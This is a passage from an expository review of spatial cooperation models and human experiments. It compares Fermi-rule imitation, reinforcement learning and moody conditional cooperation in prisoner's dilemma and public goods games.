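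With one group each, a contributor with n contributing neighbours earns r(n + 1)/5 − 1, and a free-rider with m contributing neighbours earns rm/5. If n and m are equal, the contributor is behind by 1 − r/5 at every r below 5. If n is one more than m, the contributor is ahead at every r above 2.5. So between 2.5 and 5, raising r never changes which of two neighbours earns more, but it narrows the contributor's deficit when n and m are equal. Zheng and colleagues used K = 0.1, and the deficit equals K at r = 4.5. Above this r, copying between such players becomes close to random, which fits the threshold of 4.59.

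When each player belongs to five groups, a player's payoff also depends on contributions two steps away, so payoff comparisons between neighbours near a ragged border reverse one after another as r rises. For example, if a contributor's five groups contain seven more contributions than a defecting neighbour's, she earns more than the neighbour once r passes 3.57. This lets cooperators survive at a lower r.

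The order of updating matters less, but in the same study the threshold rose from 4.59 to 4.80 when all players revised at once. The claim that learners need a smaller r than imitators is therefore safe only when both count payoffs in the same way. It also depends on the learner: Q-learners beat the imitators' threshold in this study, while plain PPO misses it by a wide margin in the others.

### Learners can get stuck too

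Exploration and memory do not protect learners from every trap. In *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) placed Q-learners on a lattice, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Mutual cooperation paid each player 1. A player who defected on a cooperator gained 1.1, and the cooperator lost 0.1. Without punishment, about 47% of players cooperated. The researchers then let each cooperator, with probability 0.2, fine every defecting neighbour at a cost to itself.

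When the cost of punishing was low, cooperation rose as the fines grew. When the cost was high and the fines were small, cooperation fell to almost nothing, far below the level without punishment. With a cost of 0.4 per fine, for example, cooperation died out at a fine of 0.62 and thrived at 0.63.

For some costs, the outcome depended on history. With a fine of 1 and a cost of 0.525, one run ended with cooperators nearly everywhere, while another with identical settings ended in almost full defection. When Zhao and colleagues gradually raised the cost and then lowered it, the level of cooperation at some costs differed between the rise and the fall.

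The players' tables show why. The players had learned to cooperate when their neighbourhood, counting themselves, contained at least two cooperators, and to defect otherwise. A compact patch of cooperators could therefore spread among defectors. In a population of defectors, however, the 1% of actions that players chose at random mostly produced isolated cooperators, whose neighbours had learned to defect when there was only one cooperator nearby.

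## Do people copy one another in this way?

In experiments, people switch strategy more often when a neighbour earns more than they do, as the Fermi update rule assumes. But payoffs influence them only moderately, and they often take up a strategy that none of their neighbours is using. Some of the apparent copying also occurs when people cannot see what their neighbours earn.

### Fitting the rule to students' choices

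Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, divided 400 first-semester biology students into groups of 16. Each group played 25 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma on a 4 × 4 grid whose edges joined up, so everyone had four neighbours. Each round, students made one choice that applied to all four games. Mutual cooperation paid each player €0.30 per game and mutual defection €0.10. A defector who met a cooperator got €0.40, and the cooperator got nothing. This is the donation game with a benefit of €0.30 and a cost of €0.10, plus €0.10 for everyone. After each round, students saw what each neighbour had chosen and earned. Neighbours stayed the same in 15 groups, and the computer reshuffled them every round in the other ten.

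Because an experimenter cannot tell which neighbour a person looked at, Traulsen and colleagues treated the best-paid neighbour who had made the opposite choice as the one the person might copy. In the groups with fixed neighbours, the chance of switching rose with the payoff gap, and the best-fitting Fermi curve had β = 1.20 ± 0.25, with payoffs in euros.

To compare this with the running example, we average payoffs over the four games and measure them in units of the cost, which gives a β of about 0.5. A player who is one unit behind then switches with odds of 1.6 to 1. Even at the largest payoff gap possible on this grid, €1.60, the fitted probability of switching is only 0.87. Yet in a population of 100, a β of 0.5 would be strong selection.

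The single curve also doesn't show that cooperators switched more readily than defectors. When Traulsen and colleagues fitted the two groups separately, cooperators who earned as much as the model player switched with probability 0.53, and defectors with probability 0.31. The Fermi rule gives 0.5 for both, so it misses the defectors' reluctance to switch.

The students also explored far more than most models assume. Defectors surrounded by four defectors switched to cooperation in 25% of 1,400 cases. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection in 28% of cases, but there were only 45 such cases. An explorer who picks a strategy at random changes strategy only half the time, so these rates correspond to an exploration rate μ of about 0.5, which is far too high for the rare-exploration limit to apply.

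The students explored less as they played. At first, copying the best-paid player in the neighbourhood could not explain 38% of choices. This share fell by about 4% per round, to roughly 15% at the end. A random choice matches the best-paid player's half the time by luck, so the share of random choices was about twice as large, falling from 76% to 30%. Simulated players who chose at random this often and otherwise copied the best-paid player reproduced the average level of cooperation in the experiment.

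### Why copying is hard to recognise

Grujić, Röhl and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (2012). About 75% of choices matched what the best-paid player in the neighbourhood had just done, but this is not strong evidence of copying. Defection was almost always the best-paid choice, so a student who ignored everyone and defected three times out of four would have matched the best earner about as often.

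Because of the payoffs, defectors nearly always earned more than neighbouring cooperators. A cooperator earned more than a defector next to her only if her other three neighbours all cooperated and his other three all defected, in which case she earned €0.90 and he earned €0.70.

To separate copying from defecting, Grujić and colleagues kept each student's choices but assigned the student random neighbours, and repeated this 10,000 times. Students could not have copied these neighbours, so any matches in the shuffled data are coincidental. The real data contained slightly more matches, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001 with fixed neighbours and 0.028 with changing ones). Some copying therefore took place, but it accounts for only a small part of the 75%.

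An experiment on a larger grid gave even weaker evidence of copying. In April 2009, 169 engineering students in Madrid played a weak prisoner's dilemma with eight neighbours each. *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation* gives the design. According to *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, more than 70% of the students' actions matched the best-paid neighbour's, but Grujić and colleagues note that this was not significantly more than chance. Simulated players who always copied the best earner ended close to either no cooperation or full cooperation, never at the level the real students reached.

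A second difficulty is that a player's payoff depends on how many neighbours cooperate. A cooperator among defectors sees them earn more than she does and gets no cooperation in return. If she then defects, she may be copying the higher earners, or she may have stopped helping people who do not help her. A Fermi curve can fit her behaviour in either case.

### Do fixed neighbours help people cooperate?

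Fixed neighbours made no significant difference in the German experiment. Cooperation started at 70.0% with fixed neighbours and 70.6% with changing ones, and declined in both cases. The median student earned €15.40 with fixed neighbours and €15.00 with changing ones. Constant mutual cooperation would have earned each student €30, and constant mutual defection €10. Traulsen and colleagues found no stable clusters of cooperators and attributed this to the students' frequent exploration.

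Groups of 16 may be too small for clusters to form, but Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, found the same result with 1,229 people. They placed 625 on a 25 × 25 lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 on a network in which people had between two and 16 neighbours. Players earned 7 units each when both cooperated, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing otherwise. Cooperation fell from about 60% to about 30% on both networks over 51 rounds. When the same people then played 59 rounds with changing neighbours, cooperation was low from the start.

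Low cooperation on the lattice does not by itself count against the Fermi rule. In the experiment, defecting on a cooperator paid 1.43 times as much as mutual cooperation. Simulated Fermi imitators on a square lattice lose all their cooperators at a ratio of about 1.07 (at K = 0.5), so pure imitators should have ended with no cooperation. The puzzle is why 30% of choices were still cooperative.

Rand, Nowak and colleagues argue in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014) that earlier experiments used the wrong payoffs. The researchers placed people on a ring, each linked to the nearest k others, and tested whether cooperation lasts when the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, is greater than k. In a laboratory at Yale, 109 students played 50 rounds with two neighbours and b/c = 6. Cooperation stayed high with fixed neighbours but declined when the computer reshuffled them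 every round.

Rand and colleagues recruited 1,163 people online for 15-round games, with b/c and k each set to 2, 4 or 6. Cooperation stabilised in the three combinations where b/c was greater than k and kept falling in the other six. When the researchers reshuffled the neighbours in those three combinations, cooperation declined there too. Cooperators had clustered together in the fixed networks, so defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators.

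Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, chose payoffs that meet this condition, with a ratio of 5 and four neighbours for each player on a 4 × 4 grid. They expected 45% to 60% cooperation but observed 30% to 40%, and defectors earned significantly more than cooperators.

| Experiment | People | Neighbours (k) | b/c or its equivalent | What happened with fixed neighbours |
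|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 400 | 4 | 3 | Cooperation fell, as with changing neighbours |
| *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* | 169 | 8 | 5.67 | No more cooperation than with changing neighbours |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 625 | 4 | 5.67 | Cooperation fell to about 30% |
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | 109 | 2 | 6 | Cooperation stayed high |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 144 | 4 | 5 | Cooperation fell to 30–40% |

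Exploration may explain the two failures in which b/c exceeded k. In their own successful games, Rand and colleagues found that 5.1% of cooperators switched to defection even when all their neighbours cooperated. They calculate that this rate raises the ratio needed with four neighbours from 4 to 4.99. In a population that explores more, a ratio of 5 is too low, and 5.67 may also be. Rand and colleagues also point out that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran each network only once, with high-school students who may have experimented more.

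The Yale and online results show that clusters can protect cooperation among people. They are not evidence that people follow the Fermi rule, because the b/c > k condition comes from a different update rule.

People may also have a simpler reason to cooperate when b/c is greater than k. A cooperator pays kc and receives b from each cooperating neighbour, so one such neighbour leaves her better off than if everyone defected. Rand and colleagues suggest that people may keep cooperating as long as they do no worse than that. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* also reproduces the effect with simulated players who learn from their own payoffs. With two neighbours, a fixed network increased cooperation at b/c = 6 but not at b/c = 2.

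### A rival rule: moody conditional cooperation

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that people's own previous choice and the number of cooperating neighbours predicted what they did next, but the largest payoff gap they saw did not. People who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours had cooperated. People who had just defected were unlikely to cooperate, and if anything became less likely to as more of their neighbours cooperated. Researchers call this pattern moody conditional cooperation.

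Grujić and colleagues fitted the pattern to the German students' choices. If x is the share of neighbours who cooperated in the last round, then

chance of cooperating after cooperating = 0.20 + 0.35x

chance of cooperating after defecting = 0.22 − 0.08x

With four cooperating neighbours, a student who had cooperated did so again with probability 0.55, and one who had defected switched to cooperation with probability 0.14. With no cooperating neighbours, the probabilities were 0.20 and 0.22, so the previous choice hardly mattered. The formulas for these probabilities do not use neighbours' payoffs.

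*A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* found support for moody conditional cooperation in all three lattice experiments it examined, but no significant evidence for copying the best earner or for pairwise comparison, the class of rules that includes Fermi. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) shows that a mixture of self-interest and a tendency to do what others do also fits the data from the 1,229-person experiment.

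To explain this behavior, Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, simulated populations of moody conditional cooperators who could revise the numbers in their formulas. They tried five copying rules, including the Fermi rule, and two rules that involve no copying. Under the copying rules, the level of cooperation usually depended on the network, many populations ended in full defection, and the formulas that survived differed from run to run. The Fermi rule led to full defection when β was high and changed the formulas almost at random when β was low.

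Players who chose the best response to their neighbours' last moves also ended in full defection. Only reinforcement learning matched the experiments. Under this rule, much as under the aspiration rule, players repeat an action more often if its payoff exceeded a target. When the target lay between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, cooperation settled at about 30% on every network, and the players' formulas settled near those fitted to people. A target above the payoff for mutual cooperation led to about 50% cooperation, while a target below the payoff for mutual defection made the outcome depend on the network again.

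This is good evidence against pure imitation but weaker evidence against imitation combined with exploration. Unlike reinforcement learning, the copying rules in these simulations could not bring back a lost strategy. Traulsen and colleagues matched the average level of cooperation in their own experiment by adding frequent random choices to copying. Cimini and Sánchez's imitators also copied one another's probabilities of cooperating, which real players cannot see.

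### Hiding the neighbours' payoffs

To test whether people use others' payoffs, Grujić and Lenaerts had 144 people, mostly students in Brussels, play 50 rounds in groups of 16. Players in five groups saw their neighbours' choices and earnings, while those in the other four saw only the choices.

Cooperation started at about 50% and fell to around 30% within ten rounds, whether or not players could see their neighbours' earnings. But players who could see the earnings responded to them more strongly. When payoffs were equal, about 29% of players switched in both versions. When the neighbours' earnings were ten points higher, the fitted probability of switching rose to 44% for players who could see the earnings and 35% for those who could not.

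The increase to 35% shows the size of the identification problem, because players could not react to earnings they had not seen. They presumably switched more often when the hidden gap was larger because the gap goes together with how many neighbours cooperate. The slope of the fitted curve was 0.064 per point with payoffs visible and 0.026 with payoffs hidden, so about two fifths of the apparent response to payoffs did not depend on comparing them. Estimates of β from experiments without this control, including the German one, are therefore probably too high.

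Showing the payoffs also seems to have reduced cooperation slightly. Grujić and Lenaerts estimate that it lowered the odds of cooperating by about 28%. But they treated all 7,200 choices as independent, even though these came from only nine groups whose members influenced one another, so the effect is less certain than their p-value suggests. The distribution of cooperation across individuals did not differ significantly between the two versions.

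An earlier experiment by Oliver Kirchkamp and Rosemarie Nagel found no difference between showing each neighbour's exact payoff and showing only the average payoff of each strategy. Grujić and Lenaerts point out that players could compare payoffs in both versions, so the result does not show that payoffs are irrelevant. They also caution that, in their own experiment, people who saw a neighbour earning more may have switched to defection out of annoyance at the inequality, which would look the same as copying success.

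### What this means for the all-defector trap

A population that behaved like these participants would not stay in universal defection, which is an absorbing state only in models without exploration. If 25% of defectors switch to cooperation when everyone around them defects, a group of 16 defectors has a 99% chance of containing at least one cooperator in the next round. Rand and colleagues measured lower rates, 15.7% where b/c was at most k and 17.4% where it was greater, but even at 15.7% the chance is 94%.

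In most of these experiments, by contrast, cooperation declines to a low level. Two quite different rules can produce this decline. Under the moody formulas fitted to the German students, a large well-mixed population settles at about 22% cooperation from any starting point, and it gets there in a single round from universal defection. Under the Fermi rule with β = 0.5 and an exploration rate of 0.3, about the rate at the end of the German experiment, cooperation settles at about 37%. The level of cooperation alone is therefore not enough to identify which rule people follow.

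The two rules differ in what happens if people explore less over time. If exploration in the German experiment had kept falling at the same pace, it would have reached 1% after about 110 rounds. Fermi imitators with β = 0.5 would then cooperate only about 2% of the time, though defection would not be permanent. Cimini and Sánchez cite a 100-round experiment in which people were still moody conditional cooperators, which suggests that exploration does not keep falling in this way.

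Exploration also depends on the game, so a fixed μ describes it crudely. In the online experiment, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 14.1% of the time when b/c was at most k, but 5.1% when it was greater. Random mistakes would not depend on the payoffs in this way, so some of what models treat as exploration is probably deliberate, such as defecting to exploit cooperative neighbours, or cooperating among defectors in the hope that they will respond.
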